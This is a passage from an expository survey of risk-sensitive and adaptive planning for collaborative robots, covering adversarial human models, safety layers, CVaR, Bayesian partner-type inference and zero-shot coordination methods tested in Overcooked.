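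The same restriction could limit the adversarial human model in a method like RAMBO, which can otherwise produce any behaviour in unfamiliar situations. For example, the robot that can offer an object quickly or slowly might have a human model that gives a 2 percent chance of the person stepping into the arm's path. With a threshold of 1 percent, the worst case is −20 for the quick offer and 0 for the slow one, so the robot is slow. With a threshold of 5 percent, stepping in is excluded and the worst case is 5 for both offers, so the robot will be quick if it breaks the tie by average return.

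The decision therefore depends on whether a small probability is above or below the threshold, and small probabilities are hard to estimate. If people stepped in at 2 of 100 recorded handovers, a 95 percent confidence interval runs from about 0.2 to 7 percent, which includes both thresholds. The true uncertainty is greater if the 100 handovers came from a few people. The designer could keep an action if any model in an ensemble puts it above the threshold, but this fails when all the models miss the same action. The designer could also consider consequences, and keep an unlikely action if it would be dangerous.

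### How much harm can a natural-looking partner do?

A designer can measure how badly the robot does at every degree of unnaturalness in the person's behaviour, instead of fixing one threshold. *Quantifying Assistive Robustness Via the Natural-Adversarial Frontier* (He, Erickson and colleagues, 2023) does this for a simulated robot arm that scratches an itch on a seated person's arm. Only the person knows where the itch is. The robot and the person together earn reward when the robot scratches the right spot and lose reward when it touches the person elsewhere.

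The researchers trained a simulated person and a robot together, kept the simulated person, and trained a new robot policy to help them. It succeeded nearly every time. Their method, RIGID, then trains a second simulated person to make this robot fail while still moving like the first. The second person maximises

−R(π_R, π′_H) − λ × D(π′_H, π_H),

where R is the team's expected return with robot policy π_R, and D measures how far the new behaviour π′_H departs from the original π_H. To estimate D, a neural network called a discriminator learns to tell the two apart, using 40 runs of the original behaviour, or ten minutes in all. RAMBO's adversary faces a similar trade-off, but λ has the opposite role here: a large λ keeps the person natural.

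RIGID repeats the training with many values of λ and gives each resulting simulated person two scores. Naturalness is how often the discriminator mistakes their movements for the original's. Harm is the team's negative reward, rescaled from 0 to 1. The *natural-adversarial frontier* is the greatest harm RIGID found at each level of naturalness. The simulated person's behaviour often changes abruptly as λ increases, so RIGID tries extra values of λ around the largest change. Each frontier took 54 training runs.

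The robot that had succeeded nearly every time proved fragile. RIGID found many failures at naturalness scores between 0.4 and 0.8, where the discriminator classified a large share of the movements as the original's.

He and colleagues summarise robustness by the area under the frontier, where a smaller area is better. They compared four ways of training the robot:

| Training | Area under the frontier | Success with the ordinary simulated person |
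|---|---|---|
| One simulated person | 0.630 | 100% |
| Three simulated people with different habits | 0.584 | 83% |
| PALM, which learns to recognise different kinds of people | 0.668 | 95% |
| One simulated person, then harmful but natural ones as well | 0.473 | 100% |

Training with three different people made the robot somewhat more robust but worse with the ordinary person. PALM had a larger area than the plain policy, although He and colleagues describe both existing methods as improvements. The last robot did best on both measures. In 15 percent of its training runs, the researchers used the most harmful people that RIGID had found with naturalness between 0.2 and 0.8. So a wider range need not make a robot timid, if the additions are few and the designer chooses them for the failures they cause. However, the robustness score favours this robot, because RIGID both supplied its training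 partners and measured its robustness.

The area also doesn't show how harm varies with naturalness, which can matter more than the total. One robot might have a harm of 0.5 at every level of naturalness. Another might fail completely with people whose naturalness is below 0.5 and work perfectly with everyone else. Both have an area of 0.5, but most designers would prefer the second.

To check the frontier against real behaviour, the researchers had eight newcomers work with two of the robots in virtual reality, and one of the researchers, acting as an expert user, tried to make the robots fail. At the same naturalness, RIGID had found more harmful movements than either the newcomers or the expert. The robot with the larger area was also easier to break, and began to rotate out of control when the expert simply stretched out an arm. Fifteen other people compared movements by RIGID and the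 newcomers that had similar naturalness scores, and saw no large difference in how closely they resembled the original.

In He and colleagues' study, "natural" means similar to one simulated person, whose habits came from training and not from human recordings. A designer could train the discriminator on recordings instead, but then anything the recorded people never did would count as unnatural, including ordinary habits. Their discriminator also looks at one moment at a time, so it would miss a person whose poses are all normal but whose timing is odd, which is a common problem in handovers.

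### What a separate safety layer can take over

The policy does not have to prevent every injury by itself, because industrial robots that work near people usually have a separate safety system that can override it. Faroni, Spanò and colleagues (2025) name two common techniques in *Learning-Based Safety-Aware Task Scheduling for Efficient Human-Robot Collaboration*. *Speed and separation monitoring* slows or stops the robot as a person comes closer. *Power and force limiting* allows contact but limits how hard the robot can press or strike.

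The main international standard is ISO 10218, which ISO revised in February 2025. Control Design's *ISO 10218 update makes functional-safety requirements more explicit* explains that Part 1 is for manufacturers and Part 2 is for the integrators who install robots in a workplace. The new editions include the requirements for collaborative robots that were previously published separately as ISO/TS 15066. According to The Robot Report, Part 2 emphasises risk assessment, so the integrator has to work out what could go wrong in each installation. The standard is for industry, and ISO (2025) lists public access among the situations that Part 2 does not cover, so a robot in a home or a public workshop needs other rules.

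A safety layer can assume the worst about a person's movements because it looks only a moment ahead. If a robot can stop in 0.3 seconds, a person who walks at 0.6 metres per second gets at most 18 centimetres closer in that time. Over six seconds, the area that person could reach is 400 times as large. A real system must assume faster movements and allow for sensor delays, but it can still guard against every physically possible movement without bringing work to a halt, and it doesn't need to predict what the person intends. The policy plans further ahead, where guarding against every possibility would restrict the robot too much, so it has to rely on a model of what people are likely to do.

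Under this division of labour, the robot loses time whenever the safety layer slows it down. Faroni and colleagues trained a robot arm to avoid these slowdowns. The arm put small boxes into one of four larger boxes on a table while a person packed, inspected and refilled items nearby. It could move at full speed only if the person was more than 1.6 metres away, and it slowed in steps as they came closer.

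The researchers let the robot choose boxes at random for about 90 minutes and recorded its speed. They then trained a neural network to predict the robot's average speed over the next 14 seconds from the positions and current destinations of the robot and the person. The network had no access to the safety system's rules, which manufacturers often keep hidden, and it did not predict the person's movements separately. Before each placement, the robot chose the box for which the network predicted the highest speed.

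| How the robot chose the next box | Average time per task | Average share of full speed |
|---|---|---|
| In a fixed order | 26.8 s | 55% |
| At random | 24.7 s | 60% |
| Farthest from the person's current position | 24.5 s | 60% |
| Highest predicted speed | 18.6 s | 74% |

The learned choice cut the time by 25 percent compared with random choice. In a second version of the task, where boxes filled up and left the robot fewer to choose from, the learned choice cut the time by 19 percent. Keeping away from the person's current position was no better than choosing at random, because the person had often moved by the time the robot arrived.

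In a simulation, the learned choice reduced the average time from 20.1 to 17.7 seconds. Training the network with safety distances that were 20 percent too large removed two-thirds of that gain, raising the time to 19.3 seconds. The real-world tests involved a repetitive job, and the person pressed a button at the start of each operation to tell the robot what they were doing. Faroni and colleagues say the method suits structured tasks best.

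Liu, de Winter and colleagues (2025), in *A Task-Efficient Reinforcement Learning Task-Motion Planner for Safe Human-Robot Cooperation*, similarly split the work between two layers. A person and a robot arm clear blocks from the same table. The lower layer checks the arm's path for collisions and plans a new one if the person's arms block it. The upper layer learns which block to fetch next, and loses reward for each new path the lower layer has to plan. It therefore learns to work where the person's arms are less likely to be. The researchers report fewer new plans and fewer repeated failures than with hard-coded planners.

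### Why a low CVaR risk does not make a robot safe

A policy trained with a strict risk measure such as CVaR still needs the safety layer, because CVaR averages over the worst outcomes and can hide the very worst. Suppose a fast handover scores 10 points, except that one time in 10,000 it injures the person and scores −1,000. Its CVaR at 5 percent is about 8. A slow handover that always scores 7 has a CVaR of 7, so the risk-sensitive robot chooses the fast one. At 200 handovers a day, it will injure someone every 50 days on average.

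A larger penalty for injury would change this choice, but only if the injury turns up in the simulations. A designer who estimates CVaR from 10,000 simulated handovers has a 37 percent chance of seeing no injury, in which case the fast handover appears to have a perfect score. Fridovich-Keil, Bajcsy and colleagues warn in *Confidence-aware motion prediction for real-time collision avoidance* that a person can always move in a way that the model gave too little probability, so a plan that appears safe may not be. CVaR also leaves out failures unrelated to the person, such as a broken sensor, unless the designer adds them to the model.

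### Does the safety layer make cautious policies redundant?

There is some case for simply maximising the policy's average return if a separate system prevents the injuries. In the example with attentive, hesitant and erratic partners, the Fast policy lost 40 points with an erratic partner because of an accident. Suppose that a safety layer stops the arm in time, so that Fast loses only 2 points. Fast then averages 8.5 points and Moderate 6.35, which widens Fast's lead from 0.25 points to 2.15. Fast also replaces Moderate as the best policy under minimax regret and entropic risk (with b = 0.1). Moderate is still best under CVaR at 20 percent, and Wait is still best in the worst case. A designer who leaves the safety layer out of the simulation could therefore choose a slower policy to avoid an accident that the safety layer already prevents.

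But a safety layer prevents only the harms it monitors. When the robot in You et al. got stuck because someone had forgotten a component, nobody was in danger, so a safety layer would not have intervened. Nor would it intervene if a robot offered a tool too early, turned a table the wrong way or dropped a fragile part. Because these failures can be rare and serious, a risk-sensitive objective might help.

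Faroni and colleagues' results support the narrower claim that a policy should anticipate the person even when a safety layer is present. Their robot maximised its *expected* speed and used no risk measure. Its times still varied less than those of the robot that chose at random, with a standard deviation of 1.7 seconds instead of 6.6 in the first version of the task. Better predictions of people can therefore make a robot more predictable even without a risk measure.

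If the simulation used for training includes the safety layer and the reward counts only finished tasks, the policy may learn to drive straight at people, because the layer always stops the robot in time. Each stop may delay the robot by only a second, but the person still has a machine rushing towards them. Faroni and colleagues' robot was encouraged to keep its distance because every slowdown lowered its score. A designer who cares about the person's comfort as well as the robot's speed would have to add a separate penalty for such approaches, since a safety layer that works perfectly will leave no accidents in the data to learn from.

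## Can the robot become less cautious as it gets to know a person?

A robot can become less cautious with a partner if it keeps a belief about what type of person the partner is and updates it after each observation. Suppose the attentive, hesitant and erratic partners from before reach for a part without pausing 90, 20 and 50 percent of the time, independently at each handover. Bayes' rule multiplies the probability of each type by the chance that a person of that type would do what the partner just did, then rescales the results to add up to one. The table shows the belief after a run of reaches without a pause, and the CVaR at 20 percent of two policies for the next handover. The Wait policy always scores 3.

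| Reaches without a pause | Attentive | Hesitant | Erratic | Fast | Moderate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 80% | 15% | 5% | −7 | 3.75 |
| 1 | 92.9% | 3.9% | 3.2% | 0.77 | 5.19 |
| 2 | 97.2% | 0.9% | 1.9% | 5.04 | 6.02 |
| 3 | 98.7% | 0.2% | 1.1% | 7.29 | 6.46 |

The robot switches to Fast after three such reaches. Once hesitant partners are nearly ruled out, the choice depends on whether the probability of an erratic partner is below about 1.5 percent.

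The robot becomes more cautious faster than it becomes less cautious. If the person pauses at the fourth handover, the probability of an erratic partner returns to 5 percent and the robot goes back to Moderate. It then needs three more reaches without a pause before it chooses Fast again, even though attentive people also pause one time in ten. If the person pauses at the first handover, the robot waits at the next one.

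The test also passes some erratic partners. One in eight will reach three times in a row without pausing, and the robot will then treat that person as attentive.

With a robust objective over the same three types, the robot never becomes less cautious. Erratic people reach without pausing half the time, so no sequence of reaches can rule them out, and the worst case stays the same. To become less cautious, the robot would have to drop types whose probability falls below a threshold, much as Bajcsy's method drops unlikely actions.

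### Planning for what the robot will learn

The table treats each handover as a separate decision. Rigter, Lacerda and Hawes (2021), in *Risk-Averse Bayes-Adaptive Reinforcement Learning*, the paper behind the fifth chapter of Rigter's thesis, instead apply CVaR once, to the total return of a run during which the robot learns. They use a *Bayes-adaptive* decision process, which adds the history h of the run to the state. The history determines the belief, so the robot can plan with the knowledge that its belief will change. The probability of the next state is an average over the possible models m:

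P(s′ | s, h, a) = Σ P(m | h) × P(s′ | s, a, m).

The total return varies because the robot doesn't know which model is true and because chance plays a part within each model. A single CVaR covers both. Rigter and colleagues prove this by letting the adversary from Chow and colleagues' result change the prior probability of each model (by a factor δ) as well as the probability of each step (by a factor ξ). The same limit applies along every run:

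δ × ξ₁ × ξ₂ × … ≤ 1/α.

For example, with α at 20 percent, the adversary could make erratic partners 2.5 times as common and double the chance that such a partner steps into the arm's path at one handover.

Getting to know a person pushes this robot towards both boldness and caution, because the adversary's unused budget carries over. Suppose the adversary halves the probability of a reassuring reach, and the person makes that reach anyway. The robot's belief about the person improves, which makes it bolder. But the adversary has saved some of its budget for later, so the risk level for the rest of the run falls from 20 to 10 percent, which makes the robot more cautious.

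Rigter and colleagues search for a policy by building a tree of possible futures. Its layers cycle through the robot's actions, the adversary's changes to the probabilities, and chance outcomes. The algorithm simulates many runs through the tree, most of them along branches that look promising for whichever player is choosing. The adversary has infinitely many options, so the algorithm starts with a few and adds more as the search returns to the same point. It uses a Gaussian process to predict which new option would be worst for the robot.

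They tested the algorithm on a betting game and a simulated road network. In the game, a player starts with 10 units of money and may bet up to six times at unknown odds that probably favour the player. In the road network, a car learns the travel times of different kinds of road. Each figure comes from 2,000 runs, and all but the last planner used CVaR at 20 percent.

| Planner | Betting, worst 20% | Betting, average | Driving, worst 20% | Driving, average |
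|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tree search with CVaR | 20.1 | 46.8 | 27.8 | 38.3 |
| CVaR in one averaged model | 19.3 | 39.9 | 20.4 | 36.6 |
| CVaR by policy gradient | 19.9 | 46.7 | 24.7 | 49.7 |
| Tree search for the average | 17.1 | 59.4 | 21.5 | 50.2 |

In the driving task, the risk-averse tree search gained about 6 points in the worst fifth of runs but lost 12 on average. The policy-gradient method gained half as much in the worst fifth and lost half a point on average, but it needed ten hours of training and did badly at a stricter risk level in the betting game.

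The planner with one averaged model fails in the same way as the averaged model of adaptability in the table-carrying example. When the researchers set it to protect the worst 3 percent of betting runs, it lost everything in those runs. The planner uses the average chance of losing a bet, 1 in 11, even after earlier losses, so it puts the chance of six losses in a row at about one in 1.8 million. The true chance is about 1.9 percent, because a first loss suggests that the odds are bad and raises the chance of a second to 55 percent.

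This method is not yet ready for a robot that works with people. The tree search took more than three minutes to compute each driving run of at most ten decisions, whereas people in the cube-passing experiment reacted within about half a second. The algorithm must also recompute the belief at every point in the tree, which rules out complicated priors. Finally, the true environment in every test run was drawn from the robot's own prior, so the robot was never tested in an environment that its prior excluded.

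The tree search also inherits the flaw that Hau and colleagues found in Chow and colleagues' method, which can lead it to choose the wrong action, with no upper limit on the resulting loss. The returns in the table are still valid because they come from simulated runs rather than the algorithm's own estimates, but they don't show how close the policies were to the best possible.

A single policy with an adjustable level of caution cannot always choose the best action from the state and the current risk level alone. *On the Fundamental Limitations of Dual Static CVaR Decompositions* (2025) describes a small problem in which starting risk levels of 25, 50 and 75 percent all lead to the same state with a current level of 50 percent, but each requires a different action there.

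### Finding the types in recordings

In the work described so far, the designer already knew the types. *Efficient Model Learning for Human-Robot Collaborative Tasks* (Nikolaidis, Gu and colleagues, 2014) showed how a robot could find them in recordings. Eighteen people placed screws in three positions for a robot to drill. During training they swapped roles with the robot, so each person could demonstrate when they would like it to drill. An algorithm grouped the 54 demonstrations by how often one action followed another, using a statistical criterion that penalises extra groups to set the number of groups.

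People fell into two types: "safe" people, who wanted the robot to wait until all the screws were in place, and "efficient" people, who wanted it to drill each screw as soon as it was in place. The researchers left each person out in turn and classified them from their own three demonstrations, matching an expert's label 96.5 percent of the time. They then used inverse reinforcement learning to estimate a reward for each type, and the robot planned with the person's type as a hidden variable.

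In a second task, the robot held a large box while a person refinished its two sides, and had to infer which side the person wanted first. In one demonstration, the person set off to the right and then turned left. The robot kept still until its belief was firm enough, then moved the box to the left. Although it had no risk measure, it waited because moving the box the wrong way would have been worse than a short delay.

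Nikolaidis and colleagues also tested how well the policy performed when people departed from their demonstrations. Real participants rarely did this, so the researchers simulated such departures by replacing some of their actions with random ones. The policy's reward stayed about the same, but the reward fell for an earlier method that learned from only one person's demonstrations. Random screw placements don't change what the simulated person wants from the robot, however, so the test provides little evidence about people whose preferences fit neither type.

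Newer methods find types in much larger collections of behaviour and let the person switch between them. Li, Shi and colleagues (2025), in *Adaptively Coordinating with Novel Partners via Learned Latent Strategies*, trained a neural network to compress recordings of artificial Overcooked players into short codes, and grouped the codes into strategies. They then trained an agent, TALENTS, to respond to each strategy. During a game, every strategy c has a weight w(c). After each action by the partner, TALENTS computes

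w(c) ← (1 − s) × w(c) × exp(−η × loss(c)) / total + s / K,

where K is the number of strategies, "total" rescales the weights to add up to one, and the loss is the negative logarithm of the probability that strategy c gave to the action. If η is 1, this is Bayes' rule followed by a small chance s that the partner picks a new strategy at random. Without the last step, a long run of evidence for one strategy would make the agent very slow to notice a change. When the researchers replaced an artificial partner halfway through a game, a version without that step failed to adjust and earned less in the second half.

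The ability to forget makes the robot more cautious in the handover example. With s at 1 percent per handover, the robot needs four reaches without a pause instead of three before it chooses Fast. With s at 5 percent, it never chooses Fast, because the probability of an erratic partner levels off at about 3.7 percent. It falls no further because an attentive person might turn into an erratic one at every handover. A designer who wants a robot to notice sudden changes must accept that it will never be certain a person is attentive.

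TALENTS avoids this problem by not being cautious at all. It acts as if the strategy with the highest weight were certainly right, which in the handover example would mean Fast from the first meeting. That may be reasonable in a cooking game, where a wrong guess wastes a few seconds.

In an online study, 119 people each played three four-minute rounds, one with TALENTS and one with each of two agents that did not infer a strategy. After the researchers removed inactive players, TALENTS scored significantly higher than both agents. People also rated it as more fluent and trustworthy than one of the two agents. Nobody played with a version of TALENTS that could not adapt, so the study doesn't separate the benefit of adapting during the game from the benefit of TALENTS' different training.

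A correct belief about a person helps only if the robot acts on it. In *Bayesian Partner Modelling enables Adaptive Replanning for LLM Coordination*, Goel, Ellendula and colleagues (2026) studied agents that use a large language model to plan in a version of Overcooked, working with artificial partners. In an open kitchen, an existing agent identified its partner's current job correctly 78 percent of the time. In 41 percent of the decisions where it was right, it still chose or continued a job that didn't fit, such as one the partner was already doing. The researchers' own agent identified the job about as often, at 79 percent, but interrupted its plan whenever the partner did something it had considered very unlikely. This cut the mismatches to 20 percent, with only two or three interruptions per game in most open-kitchen tests.

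### A person who fits no type

Bayes' rule can only divide probability among the types on the list. Suppose a hasty person, whose type is not on the list, reaches without pausing as often as an attentive one but tends to lean into the arm's path when the robot moves fast. After three reaches, the robot assigns a 98.7 percent probability to this person being attentive. More handovers raise that probability, because attentive is the closest match on the list.

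Li and colleagues point out that their update limits the damage from an unfamiliar partner, since the agent does about as well as if it had picked the closest known strategy. But the mathematical guarantee applies to the agent's predictions of the partner's actions, not to its score. The hasty person is easy to predict while the robot moves slowly, and the accident happens because the robot chooses the best response to the closest known type.

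The robot becomes overconfident if its model has no catch-all type for people nobody has thought of. A designer could add one. Suppose this type takes 2 percentage points of probability from the attentive type and reaches without pausing just as often, but each policy does as badly with it as with an erratic partner. Watching reaches can't distinguish the new type from the attentive one, so its probability stays at about 2.5 percent however many the robot sees. Fast then levels off at a CVaR of 3.75 and Moderate at 5.75, so the robot never chooses Fast, no matter how much of the same evidence it gathers.

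Another approach is to monitor how well the model predicts the person and widen its predictions when they are poor. *Probabilistically Safe Robot Planning with Confidence-Based Human Predictions* (Fisac, Bajcsy and colleagues, 2018) developed this idea for robots that move near people. *Online Update of Safety Assurances Using Confidence-Based Predictions* (2022) applies it to a robot near a human-driven car. The robot uses the model's predictions unchanged when confidence in the model is high. As it drives, it updates the region it must avoid, which grows when confidence is low because the robot then allows for a wider range of the human driver's steering and acceleration.

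The coefficient θ in the noisily rational model can measure this confidence. Suppose that walking towards a known goal has a reward of 0, walking sideways −1 and walking away −2. If θ is 3, the person walks towards the goal 95 percent of the time, and if θ is 0, all three directions are equally likely. A robot that starts out 90 percent sure that θ is 3 rather than 0 gives a step towards the goal a probability of 89 percent. After two sideways steps, that probability falls to 43 percent, and the probability of walking away rises from 4 to 28 percent. Four steps towards the goal then restore the robot's original confidence.

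This robot doesn't need to know why the person departs from the model, so it can respond to people of no known type. But it reacts only after the person has done something unexpected. The hasty partner reaches as the model predicts, so the robot's confidence in the model stays high until the accident. The robot must also detect the change quickly enough to act on it. *Fast Confidence-Aware Human Prediction via Hardware-accelerated Bayesian Inference for Safe Robot Navigation* (2026) works on speeding up the calculation this requires.

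### The person is learning too

A belief over fixed types treats the person as something to discover, but people change in response to the robot. Mahmud, Li and Wang (2025), in *Mutual Adaptation in Human-Robot Co-Transportation with Human Preference Uncertainty*, model a person and a robot who carry an object past obstacles and may prefer different routes. The robot leads at first, while the person's *stubbornness* grows:

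stubbornness = starting level × exp(discomfort / η).

Each step that takes the team away from routes the person probably prefers adds to their discomfort, which raises their stubbornness. The parameter η is the person's tolerance for discomfort. Once stubbornness exceeds 1, the robot follows the person for the rest of the task. If stubbornness starts at 0.5, a sensitive person (η = 5) takes over after 3.5 units of discomfort, and a tolerant person (η = 15) takes over after 10.4.

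Twenty people looked at pictures of four environments and said how likely they were to take each route. They also watched videos of a robot leading and said when they would stop following it. Mahmud and colleagues used the answers to set the model's parameters and then simulated human-robot teams. In one environment, the average cost was 2,280 when the simulated person always led, 2,214 when a sensitive person took over early, and 1,767 with more tolerant people. By the time the tolerant people took over, the team had gone so far along the robot's route that these people preferred it too.

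The cost function included only distance and collision risk, not the person's discomfort, so it favours a robot that leads for longer. The comparison did not include a robot that always led. Still, the simulation shows how a robot can misread agreement. Someone who ends up on the robot's route may have wanted it from the start, or changed their mind because turning back was no longer worthwhile.

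The handover example has a similar gap. The robot observes three reassuring reaches at Moderate speed and uses them to justify moving at Fast. But people may reach without pausing because the robot approaches slowly, and the same person may flinch or freeze when it speeds up. The probabilities of 90, 20 and 50 percent would then apply only at Moderate speed. A designer could raise the speed in small steps, so that each decision is based on behaviour at nearly the same speed. People can also become careless as they get used to a robot, which gradually makes the evidence from the first few handovers out of date.

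### A risk level that depends on the situation

In all of these examples, the belief changes and the designer's attitude to risk stays fixed. Wang, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *DiffCVaR*, let a robot learn when to change the risk level itself. The robot crosses a square 12 metres wide among 20 moving obstacles, which stand in for people who don't cooperate and sometimes swerve. At each step, a neural network proposes a movement and also sets a risk level β and an extra safety margin for each of the nearest obstacles. A second layer then makes the smallest change to the movement that satisfies

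average clearance − k(β) × standard deviation ≥ 0

for every way an obstacle might move. "Clearance" here is a score that falls below zero if the robot closes in too quickly for its distance. As in the bell-curve example for 1R2R, the factor k(β) is 1.75 when β is 10 percent. It falls to 0.8 when β is 50 percent, so a lower risk level keeps the robot farther from obstacles whose movements are hard to predict. The risk levels share a fixed total, which means that the robot can be bolder near one obstacle only if it is more careful near another.

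| What the robot could adapt | Runs that reached the goal |
|---|---|
| Risk levels and margins | 97.0% |
| Margins only | 92.0% |
| Risk levels only | 85.4% |
| Neither | 84.8% |
| No safety layer | 80.4% |

Adaptive margins made more difference than adaptive risk levels, which barely helped on their own. The effect on run time is unclear, because the paper reports that successful runs with the full method took an average of 6.9 seconds in one comparison and 14.4 in another.

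The 97 percent is a simulation result, not a guarantee. Wang and colleagues prove a lower limit on the probability of a safe run, but it shrinks with every step. With their total risk level of 50 percent, ten steps a second and a run of about seven seconds, the limit is below one in a million. The simulator also gave the robot the true probabilities of each swerve, which it would not have in a real crowd. Because the network receives only the last three moments, it adapts to the current situation but does not build up knowledge of individual people.

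### The robot that never finds out

A cautious handover robot can get stuck like the robot car that never tried to merge. Suppose it uses CVaR at 10 percent, so it begins with Wait. If people show how they reach only when the robot makes an offer, its belief never changes, so it waits every time and earns 30 points over ten handovers.

The robot can break this deadlock by planning for all ten handovers together. Suppose that a single offer under Moderate reveals the person's type for certain. The robot could make one such offer and then use the best policy for that person, earning 24 points with an erratic partner, 60 with a hesitant one and 97 with an attentive one. Half of the worst tenth of outcomes come from erratic partners and half from hesitant ones, so the CVaR is 42. Even a very cautious robot should therefore try one offer, provided that it applies its risk measure to all ten handovers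 together.

In practice, one offer reveals much less about the person. If the robot makes three moderate offers and continues with Moderate only if the person never pauses, its CVaR falls to about 23 and waiting is better again. The experiment becomes more worthwhile the longer the robot works with the person, because the loss from a few offers stays the same while the benefit grows. But the robot loses points on each offer when the partner is erratic, so testing would leave those people worse off.

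Ideally, the robot learns about a person while doing something useful. In *I've Changed My Mind*, Ghose, Gitelson and colleagues (2025) designed a cooking robot for people who may switch recipes halfway through. Both a salad and a stew need chopped vegetables, so the robot learns little from watching a person chop them. It therefore does these shared jobs itself and leaves the person the steps that belong to only a few recipes, from which it can infer what they are making. The robot also tracks which of the person's past actions could belong to a single recipe, and concludes that the person has changed their mind when no combination fits.

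Ghose and colleagues simulated all 870 possible switches from one of 30 recipes to another, with people who made either no mistakes or mistakes in one in ten steps. Their robot identified the new recipe sooner than a method that relied only on observation, and the teams wasted fewer steps. They also tested both methods on a real robot, with one of the researchers as the cook. When the cook switched from a berry smoothie to a fruit parfait by putting yogurt in a glass instead of the blender, the new method soon detected the change, while the other had trouble identifying the new recipe until the last step. The robot needs a complete list of recipes, strict turn-taking and 2 to 5 seconds of computation per action.

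This approach works because a helpful action can reveal what someone is cooking at no risk to them. How a person reacts to a fast-moving arm is harder to learn safely, because the robot has to move fast to find out.

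## Can simulated partners replace human data?

A robot can try anything on a simulated person without hurting anyone. Many researchers therefore do without human recordings and train an agent with a large, varied set of artificial partners, expecting real people to fall somewhere within that range. Their goal is *zero-shot coordination*, which means working well with a partner absent from training. The approach does well in video games, where one such agent beat an agent trained with a model cloned from human behaviour. But it leaves a gap for a cautious robot, because a set of invented partners contains no information about how common each kind of behaviour is among people.

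### Private conventions

The simplest artificial partner is a copy of the agent. In *self-play*, an agent improves by playing with copies of itself. This method has produced programs that can beat the best humans at Go. Carroll and colleagues point out that an opponent's odd move usually helps the agent in a competitive game, but a partner's odd move in a cooperative game hurts both players.

*Collaborating with Humans without Human Data* (Strouse, McKee and colleagues, 2021) gives the example of two agents who meet face to face and have to get past each other. There are two ways to do it, and either works if both agents use the same one. Copies that train together settle on one way and never need the other. If each training run is equally likely to settle on either, agents from two separate runs will block each other half the time.

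With more players, there are more conventions to disagree about. In *Shaping Zero-Shot Coordination via State Blocking*, Kang, Lee and colleagues (2026) placed four agents in the middle of a small grid with four destinations and rewarded them for standing on different ones. There are 24 ways to assign the destinations to the agents. Agents trained by self-play scored 990 with copies of themselves and 77 with agents from other training runs. A person who has never seen the robot before is in much the same position as an agent from another run.

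### Making the partners differ

Strouse and colleagues' remedy is *fictitious co-play*. They trained 32 agents separately by self-play, from different random starting points, so that the agents would settle on different conventions. They kept three versions of each agent: untrained, halfway to its final score, and fully trained. They then trained a new agent to play with all of these partners, which no longer learned, so the new agent had to adapt to them.

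Removing the two earlier, less skilled versions of each partner from training cut the new agent's deliveries from 10.6 to 4.7 soups per game with a cloned human, and from 8.6 to 1.0 with an untrained partner.

The researchers then had 114 people play 20 one-minute Overcooked games each. People delivered more soups when teamed with the fictitious co-play agent than with a self-play agent or an agent trained on a cloned human (p < 0.001 for both), and they preferred the fictitious co-play agent as a partner. One likely reason is that people spent much of the time standing still, and a self-play agent had rarely trained with a partner who did that.

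This result is weaker evidence against using human data than it looks. Strouse and colleagues recorded only five games per kitchen and trained the clone on half of that data, so fictitious co-play beat a model built from the equivalent of two or three games per kitchen. They also chose which agents to pair with people partly by testing them with a second clone, so human data still played a part. They suggest that combining varied partners with human-like ones might work better than using either alone.

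Later methods create variety more deliberately. *Maximum entropy population-based training* gives partners a bonus for actions that the rest of the population rarely takes. The bonus is the negative logarithm of the action's average probability across the population, so it is 0.7 for an action with an average probability of 50 percent and 4.6 for one with an average probability of 1 percent. *Learning to Cooperate with Humans using Generative Agents* (Liang, Chen and colleagues, 2024) describes GAMMA, which fits a generative model to recorded games and draws new partners from it.

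Kang and colleagues penalise a simulated partner whenever it comes near a chosen "blocked" situation, so it has to find another way to do the job. Blocking something essential, such as picking up a plate, would make the partner useless, so the algorithm chooses a situation with a probability proportional to exp(−β × ΔV), where ΔV is how much blocking it lowers the partner's expected return. When β is 1, a situation whose ΔV is 3 points higher than another's is chosen about one-twentieth as often. In the task with four destinations, an agent trained with these partners scored 957 with agents from other runs, while an agent trained with fictitious co-play scored 236.

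### An average over invented people

Most of these methods draw training partners at random with equal probability. Wang, Nativi and colleagues (2025), in *ROTATE*, point out that the agent then maximises its average return over the training set. This is the ordinary expected return, with every partner weighted equally. In fictitious co-play, a third of the partners are untrained, so the agent prepares for a population in which one person in three behaves like an untrained network, although nobody measured that share.

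ROTATE instead chooses partners by regret, which is how far the agent's return falls short of the best possible teammate's. It minimises the largest regret, a version of minimax regret. Minimising the average regret would be equivalent to maximising the average return, because the best teammate's return does not depend on the agent. The algorithm alternates between training a new partner with whom the agent has high regret and training the agent with the partners collected so far.

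Zero regret is often impossible. Suppose two players each pick one of two objects and succeed only if they pick different ones. One possible partner always takes the first object and another always takes the second. An agent that must choose immediately can guarantee at most a 50% chance of success, by choosing at random.

A partner trained to cause regret may simply become a saboteur, like the adversarial human model in RAMBO. Wang and colleagues prevent this by also rewarding the partner for doing well with its own ideal teammate, with a weight λ. Let R_max be the best return that any team could earn, and R_min the lowest that the current agent could earn with any partner. They prove that the partner and its ideal teammate then earn at least

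λ/(λ + 1) × R_max + 1/(λ + 1) × R_min.

With λ at 3, that is three-quarters of the way from bottom to top. A partner could still exploit the training objective by working perfectly with its ideal teammate and performing badly only in situations that arise with the agent. ROTATE therefore rewards the partner for competence in every situation visited during training.

Requiring partners to be competent could restrain an adversarial human model in the same way, but it would also exclude some real people. In the handover example, the best possible return with an erratic partner is 3. If the designer includes only partners with whom some policy earns at least 5, the erratic ones are excluded. The largest regret is then 2 for Fast and 3 for Moderate, so the robot chooses Fast. A cautious robot in a workshop most needs to be ready for the people this rule excludes, whereas in a game an incompetent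 teammate only loses points.

In Overcooked and a foraging game, ROTATE did significantly better than earlier methods with teammates it had not trained with. *Training Generalizable Collaborative Agents via Strategic Risk Aversion* (2026) is closer to Rigter's proposal because it builds risk aversion into the training of cooperative agents. Its main experiment in a simplified Overcooked paired 30 risk-averse agents and 30 ordinary ones with one another, so its partners were also artificial.

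### Four new methods meet real people

In 2026, four research groups tried new training methods with people, all in versions of Overcooked.

*Unifying Partner and Environment Diversity to Improve Human-AI Coordination* (Zhang, Liang and colleagues, 2026) varied the kitchens as well as the partners. Its agent, CECP, trained in randomly generated kitchens with six self-play partners, each at three stages of skill. CECP also learned to predict the next state of the game, which it can only do well by anticipating its partner. Each of 73 people played with CECP and five other agents in one of two kitchens that CECP had not trained in. CECP scored significantly higher than the other five, even though four of them had trained in that kitchen. People also found it more adaptable and less frustrating.

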